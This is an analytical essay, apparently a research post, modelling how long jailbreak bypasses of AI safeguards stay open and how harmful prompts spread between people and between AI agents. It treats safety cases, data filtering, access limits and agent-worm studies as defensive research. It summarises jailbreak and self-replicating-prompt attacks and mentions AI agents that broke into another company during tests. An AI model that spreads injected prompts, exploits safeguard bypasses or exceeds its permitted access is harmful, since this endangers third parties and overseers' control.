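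*W* covers the whole exposure window, which includes both the time to notice a bypass and the time to fix it. If noticing takes 20 days and fixing takes five, cutting the fix to one day shortens the window from 25 days to 21. The chance that at least one bypass is open falls only from 81% to 75%, and even an instant fix would leave it at 74%. Noticing in 10 days, with the fix still taking five, would lower it to 63%.

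Even a company that monitors its own systems can take a long time to notice a problem. OpenAI did not know that its AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face until a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reports, and it has since added more monitoring. The incident was not a jailbreak, and it involved OpenAI's own tests rather than a customer's account. But a few careful questions from an attacker are probably harder to notice than a break-in at another company.

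### Long projects are easier to interrupt

A bypass is dangerous only if it stays open long enough for someone to finish a harmful project. Suppose the project needs *T* days of unbroken access, and the time a bypass stays open follows an exponential distribution with mean *w*. Under this distribution, how long a bypass has already been open doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. The chance that a bypass lasts at least *T* days is exp(−*T*/*w*), and one that does will stay open for another *w* days on average. The product, *w*·exp(−*T*/*w*), is the average number of days per bypass on which an attacker could start the project and still finish it.

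| Unbroken access needed | Usable days per bypass if the average is 10 days | Usable days if the average is 5 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment | 10 | 5 | 2-fold |
| 1 day | 9.0 | 4.1 | 2.2-fold |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 1.2 | 4-fold |
| 30 days | 0.50 | 0.012 | 40-fold |

For a 30-day project, halving the average window from 10 days to five cuts the usable time to about a fortieth. If two new bypasses appear every 30 days, roughly one a year would last long enough to finish the project with the 10-day average, and roughly one every 17 years with the five-day average. For a one-day project, the same reduction only about halves the usable time.

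The fortyfold gain depends heavily on the assumption that bypass durations are exponentially distributed. If the developer instead closes nine out of ten bypasses after one day but takes 41 days to notice and close the tenth, the average is still five days. Yet the usable time for a 30-day project is now 1.1 days per bypass, more than twice the figure for exponential durations averaging 10 days. A developer could therefore halve its average and still make long projects easier to complete. Companies probably know least about the longest windows, which matter most for this kind of harm.

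Attackers can also move from one bypass to the next. If two bypasses appear each month and each lasts 10 days on average, some will overlap, and an attacker who knew about all of them would have continuous access for an average of 14 days at a time. Many projects can survive interruptions. Halving the window cuts the share of time when a bypass is available from 49% to 28%, so a project that needs 30 days of access in total would take about 106 days instead of about 62. That is 1.7 times as long, a much smaller effect than a fortyfold reduction.

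Few attackers would be good at switching from one bypass to the next, since they would have to hear about every bypass as soon as it appeared and keep an account throughout. Banning accounts does more against this kind of attacker than fixing bypasses faster, because a ban still applies when the attacker switches bypasses, provided the developer can recognise the same person in a new account.

### From testers' effort to expected harm

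This model covers only windows. To judge whether a window is acceptable, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to cause the harm and how easily they would give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, combines these factors. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

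The hypothetical developer first has experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Testers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed over time. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured, to their recorded time.

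The next step converts this time into risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*), because they make each stage of the project take longer. If a novice would finish 100 requests in 20 days with an unprotected model, and the testers needed 40 days to get 100 requests past the safeguards, the novice now needs 60 days to get equally far.

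This invented example has 20 attempts a year. For simplicity, everyone who finishes the requests has a 10% chance of success, and everyone who gives up earlier has none.

| | No AI model | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work needed | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of people who persist that long | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Compared with what would have happened anyway, the model adds 0.9 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk by making people give up, although they don't make the harm impossible for anyone.

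A universal jailbreak undermines this, because most of the work comes before the first answer. AISI's experts took about seven hours to find one for biological misuse in a well-defended system. If a novice could match that speed or buy the result, the jailbreak would add only a day to a 20-day project, which would deter almost nobody. But if the developer fixed each jailbreak within a day and the attacker had to search again on each of the 20 days, the searches would add 140 hours, or 20 more seven-hour days. Fast repair matters here mainly because it makes the attacker repeat the search, so it helps less if the attacker can adapt the old jailbreak in a few minutes.

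### Three months to respond

After release, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe makes repairs every 24 hours and also buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. Its testers keep attacking the system, for months if necessary, and may use anything they find online. The developer feeds their results into the risk calculation. If the calculated risk is heading above a set limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model.

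The month is an arbitrary placeholder. To check whether it is short enough, the researchers simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards completely. With their example settings, the yearly rate of expected harm took three months to rise above the limit, because people who had just started their projects still needed time to finish them. A developer that responded within one month would therefore have kept the risk below the limit.

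The three-month figure comes from settings chosen for illustration, so a developer would have to replace those settings with estimates for its own model. Expected harm starts to rise as soon as the safeguards fail, and someone who is already most of the way through a project may need only a few more answers. The limit applies to average harm, so a successful attack in the first week would be unlucky but consistent with the argument.

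The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some assumptions in their risk calculation are false, and propose choosing numbers cautious enough to compensate.

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of work | Software that can carry out an attack in hours |
| The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when | News of a working jailbreak attracts people who would not have tried |
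| The model helps only by saving time | The model supplies an idea that a novice would never have had |
| Extra answers beyond a fixed number a day are of little use | An attacker collects all the answers on the first day and uses them later |
| Only novices can add to the risk | A skilled group or a government uses the model |

The required speed of repair depends most on the assumption about extra answers. If an attacker can use only three answers a day, a repair after 24 hours stops the project very early. If the attacker can save 100 answers for later, the same repair comes too late, and the only protection is the difficulty of finding the jailbreak. A careful developer could assume a very high daily number, but the calculation would then show little benefit from daily repairs. Saved answers are less useful when the attacker can't predict what will go wrong and needs the model's advice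 at each stage.

Limits on expected harm are also hard to use reliably because future risks are so uncertain, although they measure risk directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most companies instead rely on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that excessive caution would burden companies with false alarms. Nobody can estimate the number of would-be attackers with much precision, so the calculation is probably most useful for finding out which assumption would change the answer.

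Developments in 2026 pose the strongest challenge to the two-week assumption. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that autonomous attacks could run continuously against many targets at once. If such an attack takes an afternoon, a month-long response is far too slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast harms as an open problem. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock, which should shorten the time to fix. It also relies on monitoring, which is more useful against fast harms because it can stop suspicious activity while it is happening.

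The restriction to novices also matters more for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum found that companies' frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded attackers might use their models, although these attackers may be able to cause the most harm. They are also the most likely to have private bypasses and the patience to save them.

### Answers nobody can take back

Some information does harm once someone has it. A repair stops the model from giving the answer again, but everyone who already received it still has it and can pass it on. Suppose a different person each day tries once to get a particular dangerous answer, and a bypass is available 5% of the time. After a year, about 18 people would have the answer. Halving the time a bypass is available would reduce this to about nine, but the total would keep rising.

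Faster repair helps even less against someone who can wait. If two new bypasses appear every 30 days, a person who needs only a moment of access will wait about 15 days on average for the next one, whether each stays open for ten days or ten minutes. Faster repair does make the person less likely to hear of a bypass before it is fixed, but this doesn't help against someone who finds bypasses themselves. The only ways to lengthen the wait are to make bypasses rarer or to keep the person off the system.

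Many dangerous projects fall in between, because the attacker needs both information and continuing help. After the repair, the attacker still has a list of materials but can no longer get help with a failed experiment. A developer can therefore take longer to block troubleshooting help than to block the facts that would let a project begin. This is a reason to put the strictest classifiers on the few answers that would be most useful on their own, even if this produces more false positives.

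Software flaws are a partial exception. An attacker can't be made to forget a flaw, but the software's maintainers can make that knowledge much less useful by fixing the flaw. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes. In the terms of the safety case, fixes lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does, but only for people who install them, and they don't make it harder to get help from the model.

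### Models that nobody can repair

The exposure window never ends for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people control everything around the model, so they can leave out the classifiers. The model's refusals are also easy to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a small amount of further training removed such safeguards at negligible cost.

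Open-weight models also limit what fast repair can achieve for closed ones. AISI reports that in a mid-2026 comparison on cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, fixing a closed model's bypass in a day instead of a week prevents little harm. A closed model's safeguards therefore matter most in the months before open-weight models catch up with it.

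The gap is an average over AISI's tests, so an open-weight model could match a closed one overall and still lack a particular dangerous skill. The newest large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, although an attacker can rent it. The gap for cyberattacks is weak evidence about the gap for biology, where some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

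*Data filtering* removes material on a dangerous subject before the developer trains the model. The model can't easily reveal what it never learned, and there is no refusal for an attacker to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models by filtering out text about biology that could help with weapons. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). AISI, which took part in the research, says filtering is more than ten times as effective at resisting such training as defences added after the initial training.

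A very small cost can still be small after a tenfold increase. When the University of Oxford announced the study, one of the researchers overstated the result by saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the training runs that restored the knowledge would cost about $50 in computing, for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

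They then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from words. Biologists use these models to predict how a change will affect a protein. The team trained versions of one such model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

Filtering limited the models mainly on viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in these proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none in some other viral families.

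The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, at a cost in rented computing of about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose roughly in proportion to model size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but if it kept rising at the same rate, a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost about $8,000, well within the novice's $30,000 budget in the safety case. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public.

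These figures come from a single training run for each version of one family of models, and they measure general skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to design a dangerous virus. They still show that filtering alone won't protect an open-weight model from someone with the missing data and some technical expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly judges that filtering slows or deters attackers more than it blocks them. It adds that language models can now help people remove these safeguards, so a lack of expertise is becoming less of a barrier.

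Filtering is still worth doing where repair will never be possible, because it barely reduces a model's other abilities and stops people who won't make the effort to retrain the model. Few developers of specialised biology models use filtering or any other safeguard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 1.4% of such models, compared with 95% of the most advanced language models, so most biology models have no safeguards to update.

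Filtering is also the slowest safeguard to change. The developer has to decide what to remove before training begins, and has to train another model if a new danger emerges later. Maiwald and colleagues mention a more flexible method, in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and can remove that part before release. The same training run then produces a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

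The study also gives some support for controlling data. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing data on some viral families had little effect on performance on the others, which suggests that a model needs data on a family to do well on it. Restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data could therefore keep some abilities out of open-weight models, provided the data isn't already public.

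### Can access rules make up for slow repair?

Restricting who can use a model makes bypasses rarer and leaves fewer people able to exploit them. In the calculation at the start, users found two bypasses a month, and the developer had to close each within 18 hours on average to keep the chance of an open one below 5%. If a smaller group of users found only two a year, the developer could take nearly ten days on average. Bypasses may not become rarer in proportion to the number of users, since vetted security professionals are better than most people at finding them. But these users could lose jobs and contracts if they misused a bypass, and the developer knows who they are.

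OpenAI used access rules in this way for GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes as the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A small group of testers got its most advanced features first, and members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, were next in line. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and accepted more false positives while it learned how people would use the model.

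OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in stages too. CNA reports that on 5 November 2026 the company gave it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised work such as developing exploits, and planned to include all approved members over the following weeks. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the programme. Because a smaller group uses each model first, the company has time to discover bypasses while few people can exploit them.

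The vetted group may not stay small, since OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). Any of their logins could be stolen. OpenAI has added identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk work. These measures protect the restricted tier in a way that retraining a classifier couldn't.

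Access rules can also fail when people rebuild the restricted tool. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI coding agents to recreate three biology tools in 12 hours on one chip without internet access. The agents received the training data and either the paper describing the tool or only its abstract. One of the tools designs molecules, and its developer has never released the program. All four agents matched that tool or came within a few percent of it on the researchers' test, and they did just as well with only the abstract. The average cost was about $13 an attempt.

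Results for the other tools were more mixed. On a protein design tool, the best agent scored up to 12.5% higher than the original. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One appeared to match it, but it had submitted a way of looking up known protein structures instead of a working model.

These scores make rebuilding look easier than it would be for an attacker. Each measures one narrow function, and the agents could optimize directly for that score. They also received the original training data, which an attacker might not have. The agents' own training material may have included the two publicly available tools, though this is less of a concern for the unreleased one. Still, a developer that restricts a simple tool but publishes its method and data should expect others to recreate parts of it cheaply. Withholding only the method may not be enough, so it may be better to protect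 the data. Safeguards on coding models also matter, as Claude Fable 5 refused the task when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried it.

Restricting access hinders defenders. Some security researchers feel that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites a TechCrunch report. This objection is serious when the open-weight models are nearly as capable as the restricted model, but weaker when the restricted model can find flaws that no open model can.

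That advantage is temporary. If the four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured also applied to GPT-6 Cyber, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. The gap may be longer for a model specialized for security, but the developer can't extend it by fixing its own safeguards faster. In that time, it can help defenders find and repair the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. OpenAI has begun to do this for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The maintainers still have to check those fixes, and everyone who runs Linux has to install them, before open-weight models catch up.

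## Does the epidemic threshold apply to jailbreaks?

The model of exposure windows did not account for people passing techniques to one another. Infections also spread from person to person, and they die out once the share of people who are immune passes a level called the epidemic threshold. If jailbreaks followed the same rule, a developer could calculate how much protection was enough. The rule mostly fails for jailbreaks that people share, but it fits better when AI systems pass a harmful prompt to each other without human help.

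### Where the threshold comes from

The standard model divides a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune. If *s* is the susceptible share and *i* the infected share, then each day

new infections = *β* × *s* × *i*

recoveries = *γ* × *i*

Here *β* (beta) is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of infected people who recover each day. An infection lasts 1/*γ* days on average, so the first case infects *β*/*γ* others, which is the basic reproduction number, R0. If each infected person infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, R0 is 3.

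As people become immune, more of an infected person's contacts can't catch the infection. If a fraction *s* of people are still susceptible, each case infects R0 × *s* others, which is less than one when *s* is below 1/R0. The infection therefore declines once more than 1 − 1/R0 of people are immune, which is 67% for an R0 of 3. Epidemiologists call this the herd immunity threshold because immune people protect everyone else.

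If a vaccine works for only some of the people who get it, more people need to be vaccinated to stop an epidemic. With an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that works 60% of the time, the share of people who need it is 67% divided by 0.6, or 111%. Even vaccinating everyone would leave 40% susceptible, and each case would infect 1.2 others on average. The vaccine would slow the epidemic but couldn't stop it alone.

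An infection below the threshold can still do a lot of damage before it disappears. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025), a review, notes that many new cases may follow when many people are already infected. If 100 people are infected and each case leads to 0.9 others on average, there will be about 900 more cases. *On COVID-19 Modelling* (2020) describes the threshold as a condition to check before an outbreak and "useless within a developing epidemic". That is too harsh in general, but the criticism is relevant to jailbreaks because developers usually learn of one after people have begun to use it.

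The threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate of R0. Early data on Covid-19 suggested an R0 of 2.2 to 2.7, but a later estimate was about 5.7, which raised the threshold from around 60% to above 80%, according to *Effect of lockdown interventions to control the COVID-19 epidemic in India* (2020). A single figure does not describe every group, either. *A Law of Large Numbers for SIR on the Stochastic Block Model* (2024) shows that an infection can keep growing in one community after the population as a whole has passed the threshold.

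### Mapping the terms onto a shared jailbreak

No published work appears to apply the herd immunity threshold to jailbreaks that people share with one another. The table shows how one might try.

| Term | For a disease | For a shared jailbreak | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Someone who can catch it | Someone who would use the technique but doesn't know it | Fair |
| Infected | Someone who has it and can pass it on | Someone who knows a working technique | Fair, though many users never share it |
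| Transmission rate | People each case infects per day | People each user introduces to the technique per day | Fair, though one post can reach thousands |
| Recovery rate | Share of cases that recover per day | Share of users who lose interest or lose their accounts per day | Weak, since they can still tell others |
| Vaccination | Protects one person at a time | A repair stops the technique for everyone | Poor |
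| Damage | Mostly to the infected person | Mostly to other people | Poor |

Some evidence supports the analogy. In the forum data that Shen and colleagues collected, about nine in ten groups of similar prompts were posted by only two accounts on average. We would expect this if users of most techniques introduced, on average, fewer than one other person to them. Such techniques would fade even if the developer did not fix them, so the developer could deal with others first. But these figures cover only accounts that posted a prompt, not people who read and used it. A prompt may also have stopped spreading because it was no better than one people already had.

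The poor fits in the table are more serious. With an infectious disease, the same person can catch the infection, spread it and receive the vaccine. With a jailbreak, users spread the technique, the developer fixes the model, and a third party may suffer the harm.

### A repair has no 67%

Vaccination protects a growing share of the population, whereas repairing a model that runs on the developer's own computers blocks a jailbreak for every user at once, if the repair holds. The developer therefore has no intermediate share to aim for. Antivirus software is closer to a vaccine because every owner has to install it, and *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) models it that way.

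If the same technique works on models from several companies, we can count the share that have been repaired. Suppose nine out of ten have. Herd immunity works because an infected person meets others more or less by chance, and most of them are immune. But someone who wants a harmful answer can deliberately try all ten models and use the one that still works, so the nine repairs give little protection against anyone willing to look.

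Coverage isn't a substitute for the immune share either. If a classifier blocks two-thirds of known techniques, the other third can spread as easily as before, and may spread faster because people whose old technique stopped working are looking for a new one.

### Delay does damage gradually

Suppose one person finds a technique and the number of users doubles every two days. There are four users after four days and 32 after ten. If the developer repairs the model on day four, the users have had a combined total of about nine days of access. If it waits until day ten, they have had about 89. Each extra two days roughly doubles the total, but there is no date when the technique switches from dying out to taking off.

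There is no epidemic threshold here, though a repair time of about 2.9 days can be mistaken for one. At this rate of growth, each user brings in one other person about every 2.9 days. If the repair takes less than that, the first user has brought in fewer than one person on average, which looks like a reproduction number below one.

With a disease, that would end the outbreak, because each new case would have the same limited time to infect others. But a repair stops all users on the same day, however recently they learned the technique, so the spread ends whether the first user has recruited fewer or more than one person on average. At 2.9 days there are about 2.7 users, but repairing the model just before then has no special advantage over repairing it just after. The developer should repair the model sooner because each day of delay does some harm, but the reproduction number doesn't set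 a deadline.

### Who uses it, and who finds it again

The epidemic threshold concerns the number of cases, which is a reasonable guide to the damage when cases are similar. Jailbreak users vary far more in the harm they can do. If each user passes a technique on to 0.5 other people on average, it reaches an average of only two people in total, including the finder. But if one of them is capable of a serious attack, the technique could do more harm than one that thousands of curious people try once. Slow spread therefore doesn't show that a technique is safe to leave unaddressed.

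Attackers also change their techniques on purpose to get past a repair, whereas germs change at random and selection favours any variants that happen to escape a vaccine. A developer can therefore infer little about a new technique from the reproduction number of the one it replaced.

Finally, people can find a technique without anyone telling them. In FAR.AI's random search, about one in 16 combinations of public techniques broke Grok 4.5, so people could easily find working jailbreaks for it independently. Suppose two people a month find a technique on their own, and each user passes it on to an average of 0.5 other people. The technique is well below the epidemic threshold, yet it gains four new users every month for as long as it works. If all sharing stopped, it would still gain two a month.

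A jailbreak that everyone has forgotten can be invented again. Health officials face a similar problem when travellers bring in a disease, but those cases come from an outbreak somewhere else. Once vaccination had eradicated smallpox, no outbreaks were left to cause new cases.

### What computer viruses add

Epidemic models have worked for software before. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White adapted them to computer viruses, according to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). They represented computers as points joined by random one-way links. Their later study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared such models with records of incidents from a large, stable group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that spread grew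 more slowly than exponentially, which the researchers could explain if people exchanged software mostly with others nearby.

In these early models, computers had similar numbers of contacts. According to *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*, there is overwhelming evidence against this for real networks, where a few points have a huge number of links. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied such networks in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) and found that the threshold could disappear, so that even a weakly infectious virus could persist.

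Hubs lower the epidemic threshold. Suppose 999 computers have two links each and one server has 500, so the average is about 2.5. If every computer had 2.5 links, a virus would persist when its infection rate per link was more than 40% of the recovery rate. The server lowers this threshold to about 1%, according to the usual approximation, which divides the average number of links by the average of the squared number of links. The virus quickly reaches the server, which then passes it to half the network. As networks grow and their hubs get bigger, the threshold approaches zero.

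Whether there is a threshold depends on the kind of network. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the usual threshold in networks where no point had an extreme number of links. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that there could be a threshold even in networks with such highly linked points, or hubs, if a point's neighbours tended to be linked to each other, as they are on the Internet. Even without a threshold, according to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a weakly infectious virus would persist in only a tiny share of computers, which fits the low prevalence of real viruses.

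People who share jailbreaks probably form a network with hubs, since a popular forum or a well-known jailbreaker can reach thousands of people at once. The threshold might then be close to zero, so even a rarely shared technique could keep spreading until the developer blocked it.

Defenders can also have the most effect by targeting hubs. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* cites a result in which immunising 20% of the hubs in one growing network prevented infection. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to remove posts from the largest forums. That might slow the spread, but developers find many jailbreaks by reading those forums. The private Discord prompts in Shen and colleagues' data took more than three months to surface in public. Driving people into private groups could lengthen the exposure window enough to outweigh the benefit of slower spread.

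### Prompts that copy themselves between agents

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps, often with a memory and access to files or messages. If a harmful prompt makes one agent pass the prompt to another, each agent becomes a host that can be infected, spread the prompt and recover separately, much like a person with a disease. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an earlier demonstration called Morris II showed that such prompts can spread through AI applications, and another called Prompt Infection showed that they can pass directly between models.

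The clearest derivation of a threshold comes from Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*. They simulated agents that each kept a small album of recent images, one of which was a harmful image that could spread. In every round, the program paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked the other about an image. An asker that carried the harmful image passed it on with probability *β*. Each carrier lost it with probability *γ* per round. The threshold follows in four steps:

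1. Let *c* be the share of *N* agents that carry the image. There are *N*/2 pairs, and the chance that the asker carries it and the answerer doesn't is *c*(1 − *c*).
2. The share of agents newly infected in a round is therefore *βc*(1 − *c*)/2.
3. The share that recovers is *γc*.
4. When carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is almost one, so the infected share grows only if *β*/2 is greater than *γ*.

If *β* is no more than 2*γ*, the image disappears, as Gu and colleagues also conclude. A carrier is the asker in only half the rounds and stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so R0 is *β*/(2*γ*). Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, where infections and recoveries balance.

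If the infection rate *β* is 0.8 and the recovery rate *γ* is 0.1, R0 is 4. Without a defence, the share of agents carrying the image rises to 75% and stays there, because agents that lose the image can catch it again. The herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 4 is also 75%, but that is the share of agents a defender would have to exceed in making agents permanently immune to stop the image. A defender could also stop it by raising the recovery rate to 0.4 or lowering the infection rate to 0.2.

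In the largest simulation, almost all of a million agents became infected within 32 rounds. The paper's abstract describes an infection starting with one agent, but this run started with about a thousand to save computation. By the paper's formula, starting with one would have taken about 14 more rounds, even if every transmission succeeded and no agent recovered. The difference is small because infections grow exponentially.

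Faster recovery slowed the infection but didn't stop it. In one setting, when agents could store only two images instead of ten, they discarded the harmful one sooner, and 54% were infected in round 16 instead of 78%. The infection still reached 90% by about round 23. These agents used an old, small model and followed a fixed schedule of conversations, so the speeds don't apply to commercial agents, but the argument about recovery does if agents meet in a roughly similar way.

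### A cure that also spreads

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that met their condition. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried one in the same kind of simulation. A few agents under the defender's control look for suspicious answers. When they find one, they create a harmless image that other agents will choose over the harmful one and pass on in the same way. An agent is immune as long as it keeps this cure in its album.

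With four defending agents out of 128, at most about 3% of agents were still infected by round 50, compared with at least 94% without the defence. But infections first peaked at 55% to 78% of agents, and by round 32 about 84% to 92% had been infected at least once. For a harm that takes a single action, most of the damage would already have happened by then. Using 16 defending agents lowered the peak to about 40%.

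Because the cure spreads from agent to agent, a defender no longer has to immunise a certain share of agents directly. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the system recovers if the cure replaces the harmful image more readily than the harmful image replaces the cure. Their detector missed 12.5% of harmful answers in a single exchange, but this mattered little because a defending agent usually encountered the harmful image several times.

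An attacker can respond here too. When the researchers released a new harmful image based on the cure, a second outbreak followed, with a much lower peak than the first. They argue that a cure is always easier to make than a harmful image, because the image has to cause harm as well as spread. That is plausible for their simulation, the only setting they tested. In practice, a company would also have to be comfortable releasing something that spreads by itself through other people's agents.

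### Newer evidence from 2026

Reproduction numbers for agents are hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplied its measured success rates, from 40% to 84% depending on the model, by an assumed five contacts per agent per cycle. It also gave much larger numbers that account for agents staying infected, assuming operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead counted infections in simulated workplaces and social groups, where 30 personal assistants could affect each other only through the files their users shared.

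| Source | What the reproduction number counts | Value | Assumed or counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | Infections per agent in one cycle | 2.0–4.2 | Contacts assumed |
| *AgentWorm* | Infections per agent until it recovers | 21–32 | Contacts and recovery assumed |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Infections caused by each agent infected early | 1.3–2.1 | Counted in simulations |

The counted values are the better evidence, and they are much lower but still above one. The infection reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the group. It grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, because each new infection could not happen until a user opened an infected file. The reproduction number fell below one only as uninfected assistants ran out.

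The infections were spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and it and the assistants it infected accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in that run. Resetting an assistant's memory removes its infection, but an infected file can reinfect it. In one run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. The assistants' recovery rate therefore doesn't describe the whole outbreak, because files that are still infected can keep it going.

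The experiments also favoured the attacker, who could keep helping the prompt survive from outside. In a test on another model without that help, infected assistants left the instructions out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step and about 65% at later steps, so fewer chains of infection continued. However, the researchers had to search for a prompt that spread well, which took 109 test runs for the easiest model and 4,002 for the hardest. Doctors can estimate a disease's R0, but an attacker can raise a prompt's R0 by putting in more work.

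*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how harmful behaviour spreads when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. In the simplest version of the paper's model, R0 is the number of times an infected agent hands work to others before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient continues the harmful behaviour. On 20 test tasks, the language models took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal cases, and in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited a half-finished harmful task. If the true chance of transmission were 40%, R0 would exceed one when an infected agent handed over its work more than 2.5 times before recovering. At 95%, the limit would be about one handover.

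The researchers rightly say that their experiment doesn't measure R0, because it never tested whether the recipient would infect others. In their model, agents can also begin misbehaving spontaneously and relapse after recovery. A low reproduction number limits how far each case spreads but doesn't prevent cases from starting in these ways. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a system that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one new case.

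The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to tell these processes apart in practice. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and many exchanged messages on a shared board. Wu, Ying and colleagues note that nobody has established how the agents first came to use the board. It would be transmission only if they told each other about it, and they may instead have found it independently or received the same information with their tasks.

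There is little evidence of self-copying prompts outside experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report from OpenAI that such prompts emerged while the company was training its models to resist attacks, with no observed effect outside simulated tools. This suggests that agents, like people, can discover a bypass on their own.

### What a developer can still use

The growth rate of a shared jailbreak is worth measuring, even though the epidemic threshold isn't. Suppose one technique has 20 users and isn't spreading, while another has four users and doubles every two days. After ten days, the first still has 20 users and the second has 128. If the techniques enable the same harms and their users are equally capable, the developer should fix the second one first, even though it has fewer users today.

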